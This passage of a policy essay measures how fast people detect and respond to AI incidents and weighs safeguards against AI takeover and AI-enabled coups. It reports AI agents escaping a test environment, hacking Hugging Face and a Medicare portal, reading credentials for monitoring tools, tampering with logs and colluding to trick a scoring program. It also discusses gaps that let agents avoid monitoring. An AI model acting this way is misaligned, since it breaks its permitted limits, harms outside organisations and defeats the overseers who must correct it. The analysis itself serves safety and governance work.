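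| Misaligned AI prepares and strikes | Superhuman at planning, deception and probably hacking | Keeping the secret and replacing human labour | Months to years of preparation, then hours or days | Low until late |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | Cheap and capable enough for organisations to prefer it to people | Adoption across the economy and government | Years or decades | High, but with no clear attacker |

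## Measuring how quickly people notice and respond

Estimates of how long it would take to seize power with AI are still guesses, but how long people take to respond can partly be measured. Several times in 2026, AI systems broke into outsiders' computers, and companies and governments had to notice, work out what had happened and act. None of these systems was trying to take power, but the incidents left dated records of how people responded when AI did something its developer did not intend.

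In the table, a dash marks a step without a firm date.

| Incident | Event | Developer finds out | Contained | Those affected know | Public knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July at Hugging Face, 19–25 July at OpenAI | By 16 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | From 14 September | 10 September | 24 September |
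| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with posts | By June | — | — | June | 4 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | — | — | — | 30 July |
| Google's test breaches | From May | — | — | — | About 19 September |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | 20 September | 20 September | — | By 25 September |

Two incidents each became public within about five days, and in both, someone was monitoring the affected systems at the time. The Medicare, Anthropic and Google incidents each took at least three months to become public.

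### Fifty-four days between seeing and stopping

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet connection. Agents running on these models got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier.

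| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the work continued |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had administrator-level control of the server | Took the server offline, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
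| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity linked to the server | Began stopping the tests after 5 hours and 34 minutes |

The repairs after the July outage did not last long. Agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

The response took 54 days counting from late May, or under six hours counting from the last alert. Most of the 54 days passed after people noticed the signs but before the right people understood what they meant. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or why they mattered, although another team had seen them in May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed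 to act on them.

Even a delay of hours gave the agents time to do a lot. Between the alert on 19 July and the first shutdowns, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. They also completed one of the test's challenges three minutes before staff began to stop the test.

Hugging Face was faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which means two to five days after the agents first got in. AI helped it flag the attack and analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. But the commercial AI models it tried first refused to process the attack data, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers, and now advises others to have one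 ready.

Hugging Face still didn't know who had attacked it when OpenAI, a customer, asked on 17 July whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they might be investigating the same incident. Until then, each company had only part of the evidence needed to explain the attack.

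### Ninety-seven days in the Medicare case

The best record of a government's response comes from Australia, where the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. In November, ministers released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used to reconstruct how news of the breach spread. The dates below are in Canberra time, which puts the breach on 19 June instead of 18 June.

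| Step | Date | Days since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency responsible, Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm the weakness | 15 September | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 |
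| The Prime Minister tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

Nobody in the Australian government could have known about the breach for the first 83 of the 97 days, or 84 counting from 18 June. OpenAI found it only because the company went back through billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Jason Kwon accepted that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

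The government's own delay was shorter but still two weeks. OpenAI had written to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator heard no sooner than the Prime Minister's office.

The low stakes probably explain some of this. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal held non-sensitive data, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Officials would presumably have phoned the Prime Minister sooner about an attack on the power grid, but someone would still have had to tell the officials about it first.

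### Incidents that outsiders found first

As in the Hugging Face case, outsiders saw evidence of other incidents before the developer spoke about them. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of their tests.

Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Moderators had begun deleting pages in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers inferred that the company's staff had probably found out and shut the agents down.

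If they were right, some people at OpenAI knew for weeks or months and told nobody outside the company. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after the researchers published. In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, it said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised to publish a framework for such reporting.

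By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so the incidents with a public timeline are a small sample. The sample is also biased towards incidents that were discovered and made public quickly. A count made in December, for example, will miss a November incident that takes three months to become public, and no count will include an incident that nobody ever discovers. The true delays are therefore probably longer than those in the table.

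### How long it took to halt work, and how long the halts lasted

Stopping a single test takes hours, but OpenAI took much longer to stop everything connected with the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

| Trigger | Time until the halt | What OpenAI halted | Length of the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server outage, 5 July | Same day | Hacking tests | About 2 days |
| Alert, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes | The hacking test that caused the alert | Still off in late August |
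| Link to Hugging Face, 20 July | 5 days | All training and use of the unreleased model | — |
| Hugging Face attack and concern about the coming Astra model | Announced 29 days after the link | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | 2 weeks |
| Escape to the internet, 20 September | Same day | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |

A shutdown can also be incomplete. On 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved, but on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more version that they had overlooked. This happened even though everyone involved wanted the models off and the models were on the company's own computers.

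The August pause was partly a response to the attack and partly a precaution. According to tbreak, which cites the BBC, OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety rules class as "critical". The company kept its largest planned training run on hold beyond the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August.

OpenAI ended its September pause in frontier model training on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found routes to the internet, and the company says it has closed them. It says it found no easy route that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors.

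Outsiders had little say in when the pause ended, and they didn't learn that it had ended until 23 October, 22 days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

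Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity (Fortune, 2026). If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. That allows an hour in total, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

The rule would work well for an alert that nobody has time to examine, but less well for one like the alert on 27 June. Staff examined that alert, correctly traced it to the hacking test, and decided that the test could continue. A deadline for clearing alarms can't prevent this kind of mistake unless the company has also decided which behaviour requires a halt. In its report, OpenAI promises to set such thresholds and to settle who has the authority to pause work or isolate a system.

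### What the reporting laws require

Companies chose when to disclose most of these incidents. Three sets of rules now impose reporting deadlines, but each covers only certain events.

| Rules | Deadline | Report goes to |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in the urgent case a suitable authority |
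| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office |

The EU's law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set specific deadlines. Those come from the voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

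If such deadlines had applied in the Medicare case from 12 August, when OpenAI had recorded the breach, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's deadline, by 17 August under the EU's five-day deadline and by 27 August under California's. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Even the shortest deadline would have cut the 83 days only to 57, because all of them start when the developer finds out about the breach, so a developer that never searches its old records would have nothing to report.

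How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its deadline for reporting one. California's law requires developers to report theft of a model or loss of control over it only if someone is killed or injured. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face or Medicare incidents, so a developer could argue that neither had to be reported. The early stages of a takeover or a coup might not qualify either, because the AI or people behind it would try to avoid visible harm until late.

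Making new rules takes much longer than any of these deadlines. California's bill, one of the quicker ones, took almost a year from its introduction in January 2025 until it came into force on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. Australia was already preparing AI legislation for 2027 when the Medicare breach became public, and it is now considering mandatory incident reporting. Any resulting law will arrive at least six months after the breach. In an emergency that lasts weeks, governments will have to rely on powers they already have.

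### Plans for losing control of an AI system

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (RAND Europe, 2025) divides the task into detection, escalation and containment. In the OpenAI cases, escalation was often the weak point. One team knew about the agents' messages in May, but another team handled the July outage without knowing about them. In Canberra, a cybersecurity team had OpenAI's email eight days before the Prime Minister's office heard about it. Better sensors would not have fixed either problem, because people needed to know in advance whom to tell and how soon.

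Investigations are slow too. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. They had spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices. Afterwards, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It also suggests starting with narrower investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner.

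This would help most if governments and companies agreed the terms before an incident. OpenAI itself set the terms of the Hugging Face review. Fortune notes that the review covered only about a week and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues said that, beyond what their report notes, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. That offers some reassurance about the week they studied, but not about events outside it.

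### The channel between Washington and Beijing

If an AI system escaped across borders, or one country feared that another was losing control of its AI, the governments would also have to talk to each other. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. The US account called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

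Communication between rival governments has been dangerously slow before. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries opened a direct line about ten months later, in August 1963.

An AI channel could save the same kind of time, but only once one of the governments knows of something to report. The Australian government didn't know about an intrusion into its own portal for 83 days. A government may also doubt a warning from abroad, because the claim that an AI is acting on its own could be an excuse for a deliberate attack. The channel would be least useful in a coup, because the people who control it might be the ones seizing power.

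### How far these cases carry over

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes about 1,200 agents that worked together for days to trick the program that scored them. They also tried to tamper with logs, so some concealment occurred without any plan to take power, but they left thousands of messages where staff could find them. An AI preparing a takeover would have a much stronger reason to hide, and people could take longer to notice it than in any case measured in 2026.

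People may not always be this slow. OpenAI's staff had to learn what agents writing to each other might mean, and they should recognise it sooner next time. In September, OpenAI stopped the affected work on the day of the escape. This is encouraging, although that incident was simpler and staff were on the alert after a summer of bad publicity. People also move much faster when the danger is obvious, as South Korea's lawmakers did on the night martial law was declared.

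One of the investigators was less hopeful. In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, they called the attack a major warning shot and suggested that it "might be the last one we get". Nobody can know whether it will be, but developers who respond by retraining their models may remove only the signs of trouble, as the company does in one ending of *AI 2027*.

The unreleased models also ran with fewer safeguards than the public ones. OpenAI says the review system in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in the attack, but the tests ran without it. Weaker safeguards inside the company matter for both scenarios, because a misaligned AI, or an executive who wanted an AI with a secret loyalty, would probably begin preparing there.

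These figures are a poorer guide to coups. In most of these incidents, the company had reasons to tell someone eventually, including its reputation and the risk that outsiders would speak first. An executive planning to seize power would want to keep quiet. He could classify an alert as a false alarm, limit what reviewers see or dismiss the employee who raised it. Reporting laws put the duty on the developer, which he would control. In the wiki episode, a company kept an embarrassing incident to itself for some time, even though nobody was plotting anything and the evidence was on a public website.

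A coup planned inside a company might therefore go undiscovered indefinitely unless an employee speaks out or an outsider has independent access to the records. Whistleblowers could lead to much faster discovery, and California's law protects some of them from retaliation. Once the news was out, the later steps might go faster than they did in Australia, since an attempted coup would get a Prime Minister's attention sooner than a breach of a statistics portal. But officials would first have to believe the news, and the accused could offer them another explanation.

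## Working out the response window and what fits inside it

Outsiders might have years, weeks or no time at all to stop a seizure of power, depending on assumptions that nobody can yet test. A calculation can still show which assumptions matter most and which measures would be too slow. It involves subtracting a response delay from the window, and the events of 2026 provide four delays to use.

| Delay | What took that long | Where it applies |
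|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | OpenAI halting work after the escape of 20 September | Staff are on the alert and control the systems |
| 54 days | OpenAI's staff going from the first odd messages to stopping the test | Insiders see the evidence but don't understand it |
| 84 days | News of the Medicare break-in reaching the Australian government | Outsiders depend on the developer to tell them |
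| About 13 months | An independent estimate of Anthropic's acceleration reaching the public | The sign is a change in a trend |

A real plot could go unnoticed for longer than any of these. The 84 days also cover only the time up to an email, before any remedy, and the Australian government needed two more weeks after that.

### Four worked windows

All the dates in this table are assumptions. Only the delays come from observed cases.

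| Case | First visible sign | Point of no return | Window | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An elected leader removes checks while AI improves gradually | End of year 1 | End of year 6 | 5 years | 84 days | 4.8 years to spare |
| A company secretly builds up a force during a fast takeoff | End of month 4 | End of month 6 | About 60 days | 84 days | 24 days late |
| Society gradually hands control to AI | End of year 2 | End of year 10 | 8 years | 13 months | 6.9 years to spare |
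| A misaligned AI prepares in secret, then strikes | 20 days before the end of month 12 | End of month 12 | 20 days | 54 days | 34 days late |

The two slow cases may leave less time to respond than they seem to, because the delays of 2026 were mostly the time it took for news to travel or for someone to confirm it. When a leader weakens a court, the news spreads at once, but people still have to agree that it is dangerous and find a lawful way to respond.

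If the leader took office after an election and the country votes every four years, only the vote at the end of year 4 falls inside the window. If most voters still see the leader's actions as separate reforms then, the next vote comes in year 8, two years after the point of no return. If cheap AI labour helped the leader reach that point in three years instead of six, the window would shrink to two years and contain no election. Even one election may not be enough, since Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán only at the fourth election after he took office.

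The gradual loss of control to AI also leaves less time than the table suggests. Establishing the trend might take 13 months, as it did at Anthropic. If governments then needed a law like the EU's AI Act, which took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, 43 of the 96 months would remain for agreeing that the trend was harmful and drafting a proposal. If the point of no return came at the end of year 6, the window would be only 48 months, and the law would come five months late even if agreement and drafting took no time. A law passed in about a year, as California's was, would leave 23 of those 48 months for agreement and drafting.

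The secret build-up is the case in which small changes matter most. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Change | Window | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 days | 84 days | 24 days late |
| The sign appears a month earlier | 90 days | 84 days | 6 days to spare |
| The build-up takes nine months, with the sign still two-thirds of the way through | 90 days | 84 days | 6 days to spare |
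| People respond in 54 days | 60 days | 54 days | 6 days to spare |
| The whole build-up runs twice as fast | 30 days | 84 days | 54 days late |
| The force becomes unbeatable a month before it is complete | 30 days | 84 days | 54 days late |

If the government then needed two weeks to act, as it did in Canberra, none of the three favourable changes would be enough on its own, but two of them together would be. With a sign one month earlier and a response in 54 days, the government would have 36 days to spare, or 22 if it then took two weeks to act.

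If a misaligned AI prepares in secret, the length of its preparation hardly affects whether people can respond in time. If it prepared for two years instead of one but still gave itself away only 20 days before the end, a 54-day response would still be 34 days late. If odd results appeared in the developer's records 100 days before the end, the same response would succeed with 46 days to spare. A response would also succeed if staff recognised the sign and stopped the work the same day. But a shutdown by the developer would not be enough if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere.

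*AI 2027* gives a longer window of about three months for insiders, which could plausibly be up to five times shorter or longer. If the window's length were spread evenly across that range on a log scale, a response that took 84 days would be in time in 52% of cases, one that took 54 days in 66%, and one that took 30 days in 84%. That distribution is assumed only for convenience, but the example shows how much a faster response helps even when nobody knows how long the window is.

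### Measures that must exist before the first sign

A government can't write rules, train auditors and find a second supplier of military AI in 60 days. Forethought considers it especially practical to put new rules that protect against coups in model specs, which describe how developers want their AI to behave, and in the contracts under which governments buy AI.

Under the rules it proposes, AI systems would follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. No single person could command enough military AI to stage a coup, because orders would have to go through several officials or be approved by several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. Government AI would not serve the interests of a party, and private companies could not develop powerful AI-designed weapons on their own.

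Forethought admits that such rules are hard to write. Inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a rule to follow the law might not forbid it. In a constitutional crisis, both sides would claim the law supports them, and the AI would have to choose one or do nothing. A system may also fail to recognise a coup from a single conversation, since many steps resemble lobbying or ordinary security testing. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep logs and review them for patterns that appear only over many sessions.

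Audits for secret loyalties need even more preparation. Auditors would need access to the inside of the model and its training data, and ideally to the training code and its full change history. The methods also need more research. Companies can make tampering easier to detect by computing a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and storing it in several safe places. If someone alters the model later, the fingerprint no longer matches. Fingerprinting can't detect a loyalty that was already there when training ended, so Forethought also recommends having different teams control different stages of development and several people review all the code. It suggests testing the whole system by having a team try to insert a secret loyalty under realistic conditions without getting caught.

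These defences have to hold against the chief executive, who could demand special permissions, and they have to be running already. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 85 days from start to publication with the company's cooperation, though it was not a search for secret loyalties. An audit that long, ordered at the first sign of the secret build-up, would end 25 days after the point of no return.

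Buying military AI from several independent companies limits how much one disloyal company could control. With three suppliers of equal size, each would still control a third of the systems, far more than the 10% that Davidson thinks might be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. Using several suppliers therefore helps mainly if the other systems are set up to defend the constitution in a crisis. Bringing a new weapons supplier into service can take years, so the military has to decide to use several before it relies on any one company.

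Disclosure lengthens the window by making the first sign visible earlier, without slowing anything down. Forethought wants companies to report what their AI systems can do, who uses them, for what purposes and with how much computing power, including for systems used only internally. If the details are too sensitive to publish, they should go to a significant number of employees, to expert bodies and to legislators from all major parties. In the build-up example, a report that revealed the project at the end of month 2 would lengthen the window from 60 to 120 days, and an 84-day response would succeed.

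Forethought argues that safeguards might prevent most coup attempts, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. Someone powerful enough to attempt a coup might be able to remove the safeguards first, but anyone who tried would meet resistance from others who benefit from them. Even powerful people have a reason to support safeguards while they don't yet know who will be in a position to take over.

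The argument about opportunity is the most convincing of these. Forethought also argued in 2025 that a government can't change the terms of an AI contract on its own. The US government's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 showed that this may offer little protection, because the government could turn to another supplier. Contract terms would hold better if all the leading suppliers insisted on the same ones, or if a law required them.

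### Measures that can still work afterwards

Some responses are fast enough for even a short window. The times in this table come from cases described earlier.

| Measure | Time it took | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An officer withholds permission | Immediate, and it held up the helicopters over Seoul for about 40 minutes | The operation still needs that officer |
| A legislature votes down emergency rule | 2 hours 34 minutes | Members can meet, and forces obey the result |
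| A developer stops one test | 5 hours 34 minutes after an alert | Staff understand the alert |
| A developer stops every version of a model | 9 days, because staff overlooked one | The developer knows where all the copies are |
| A court removes a president | About 4 months | The president has not already neutralised the court |
| A legislature passes a new law on AI | About 1 to more than 3 years | Legislators agree that there is a problem |

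The fastest measures depend most on people AI could replace. Continuing to require human approval for the use of force would preserve some of this protection, but it would also slow down an army facing an enemy without such rules.

Halting training works well against a misaligned AI that is still inside the company. It works less well against a coup, because the person with the authority to halt may be the one planning it. A halt ordered by a government or a court would avoid that problem, but officials would need to know which data centres to check. A halt also would not stop robots already in service.

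Having less time to respond makes decisions worse, as well as harder to reach in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which the events of the last hundred years happen in ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the ultimatum from the Soviet leader, Khrushchev. The delay in decoding Khrushchev's long message would have taken up more than a third of the crisis. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

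The paper compares this to a century of normal technological change in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times today's pace, an 84-day delay would allow 840 days' worth of progress, or about 2.3 years, so people would face a different AI from the one they had agreed to stop.

Governments and companies can avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand which findings require a halt, who can order it and what evidence would justify starting again. OpenAI's rule that staff must clear an alarm within an hour or pause the work is a small example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles that would keep governments from using advanced AI in an emergency. This could save weeks, but a government would be taking a serious risk if it relied on one company's AI to investigate that company.

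### Slowing development

Slower AI progress lengthens the window if the seizure depends on that progress. In the build-up example, the window would grow from 60 days to 84 only if everything took 40% longer. But slower research would not delay a company that already had the AI it needed and was waiting only for factories.

A pause in training before a seizure begins delays the seizure but doesn't lengthen the response window. If all the leading companies stopped training for three months, the start of the plot, the first sign and the point of no return would all come three months later, and the window would still be 60 days. The pause would help only if people used the time to put safeguards in place. A pause that starts after the first sign delays only the point of no return, so it adds directly to the window, provided that the plotters or the misaligned AI can't continue without training.

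Calls for a slowdown grew in 2026, including a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a 12 September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

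Companies have a reason to coordinate a slowdown, because one that slows down alone loses its lead, and its rivals may be less careful. But a voluntary slowdown lasts only while every leading company believes the others are keeping to it. Someone planning to seize power with AI would also have a strong motive to cheat, so an agreement without inspection might slow down everyone except the most dangerous participant.

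METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled shows how much any agreement would have to change, since halving the current pace would only return Anthropic to roughly where it was before October 2025. The finding doesn't show that the call failed, because most of the period it covers came before the essay.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's proposal that has clearly begun. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the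 architecture of the models.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty (Accenture's AI business) and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

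Evaluators of this kind could lengthen the window considerably, because they are outsiders who could see evidence in a company's records on the day it appears. The gain depends on whether they have time to look. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, also quoted there, welcomed the arrangement and hoped that other developers would copy it.

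Krell's objection is strong if evaluators have to review everything, but weaker if they can choose what to check without warning, because a plotter could not know which records would go unchecked. Keeping evaluators independent is a harder problem. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A chief executive with something to hide could pick a friendlier evaluator or end the arrangement, though ending it suddenly would be a warning sign.

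The limits on access also matter more for coups than for AI takeovers. METR can examine tests and training records, where evidence that a model is misaligned would probably turn up, but not customer data, which might hold the evidence that an executive was secretly preparing systems for a military customer. METR's November assessment began before the embedded team's work and under a separate arrangement, according to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that ETV Bharat reproduced, so it doesn't show how well the team works.

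### The White House accord

The US government chose voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining the most advanced models before release, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

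The accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Technical controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that those controls work, as does an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord allows for the measures to become law later.

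On 3 December, officials and companies met to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the following dates.

| Step | Date | Days after the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | 93 |
| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | 124 |
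| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim) | 31 January 2027 | 124 |

By early December, the accord had mostly produced a timetable. Its earliest deadline falls 93 days after the signing, which is quick by the standards of legislation but longer than the 60-day window of the secret build-up, and hiring an auditor only begins an audit. These delays are a good argument for starting before an emergency. A federal Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

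The accord would probably do more against misaligned AI than against a coup. It specifically covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to systems in unintended ways. An auditor who checked those areas would not look for a secret loyalty unless someone added it to the task. The company also hires the auditor. If the chief executive were the danger, much would depend on whether the board committee was willing and able to act against him.

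### One project or many

Some measures reduce one of the two risks and increase the other. The clearest example is central control of advanced AI, whether by a government or a single company.

The case for a single project is serious. It could pause for half a year to investigate a suspicious result, at least until a foreign rival came close, whereas companies that are a month or two apart cannot do that without falling behind. Inspectors would have one place to examine, so a misaligned system would be easier to notice, and thieves would have fewer copies of the best models to steal. Central control would also keep AI that can design weapons away from terrorists. Someone who thinks a misaligned AI is by far the greater danger could reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup in exchange.

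But central control removes people who could stop a coup. If a single project has the best AI, outsiders may not have a system good enough to find a secret loyalty. Whoever runs the project also gains exclusive access to that AI, which several routes to a coup depend on. And merging the projects in one country doesn't end a race with another country. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes both problems.

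The problem is worse if a head of state could use AI for a coup before a misaligned AI could take over by force, because an early merger would then raise the risk of a coup years before it brought its main benefit. That is a reason to delay a merger, though people who expect a very fast takeoff might answer that there would be no time to arrange one later.

Wide access to AI would give opponents of a coup their own AI advisers and defences against hacking, and more people would notice unusual behaviour. But more people could also misuse dangerous abilities, more companies would race, and shutting down every copy of a misaligned system would be harder.

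Forethought thinks the choice is less stark than this, because access could go to several trusted groups rather than to one person or everyone. Compared with giving access to one person, this greatly reduces the risk of a coup and adds little risk from terrorists. Another option is to give nobody access to a dangerous ability, but then the safeguards would have to be impossible to get around, because a person who got around them would be the only one with the ability. Forethought recommends different arrangements for different abilities.

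| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Weapons development | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing it |
| Hacking | At first only those who protect critical systems, with several parties monitoring them |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Strategic advice | Usually the public, and otherwise employees, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

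Forethought would avoid a central project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks, and would build protections against a coup into any plan for one. This seems the best compromise, because most of the benefits of central control come from developing AI in one place and don't require putting one person in charge, which is the main source of coup risk. A single project with several independent inspectors, any of whom could stop it, would keep much of the benefit. This would be politically difficult, because a government that had just taken control of the most powerful technology in the world would have to share that control with its opponents, and keep sharing it during a crisis.

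Sharing access also differs from having independent systems. If the president, parliament and courts all took advice from the same misaligned model, wide access would have made the takeover easier. Separately developed systems would protect better against this, and against a secret loyalty, but they require several developers, so the race between developers would return.

A similar conflict affects the power to switch AI off. To prevent an AI takeover, people need to be able to shut down any system at any time. But a coup plotter with that power could switch off the military systems that would resist and leave only the loyal ones running. Requiring several officials to approve a shutdown would protect against the plotter but delay the response to an AI takeover. One way to reduce the conflict is to let a developer halt its own research systems immediately, since a mistake there would do little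 harm, and to require several approvals for shutting down large parts of an army.

### Common errors in these estimates

A frequent error is to start timing at the first public sign. OpenAI began containing the Medicare breach on 14 September, and the Australian public learned of it on 24 September, so counting from the announcement would put the start of the response ten days before the incident. If an estimate measures the window from the first trace in a company's records but the response delay from the first news report, it will make a response look far more likely to succeed than it is.

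Another error is to assume there is no problem because none has been reported. Hearing nothing is stronger evidence of safety when a problem would be more likely to become public. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a plot, and a 20% chance that a real plot would become public within a year. After a year without news, the chance of a plot has fallen only to about 8%. If embedded evaluators had an 80% chance of finding and reporting a real plot in that year, it would have fallen to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show how evaluators can provide evidence of safety even when they find nothing.

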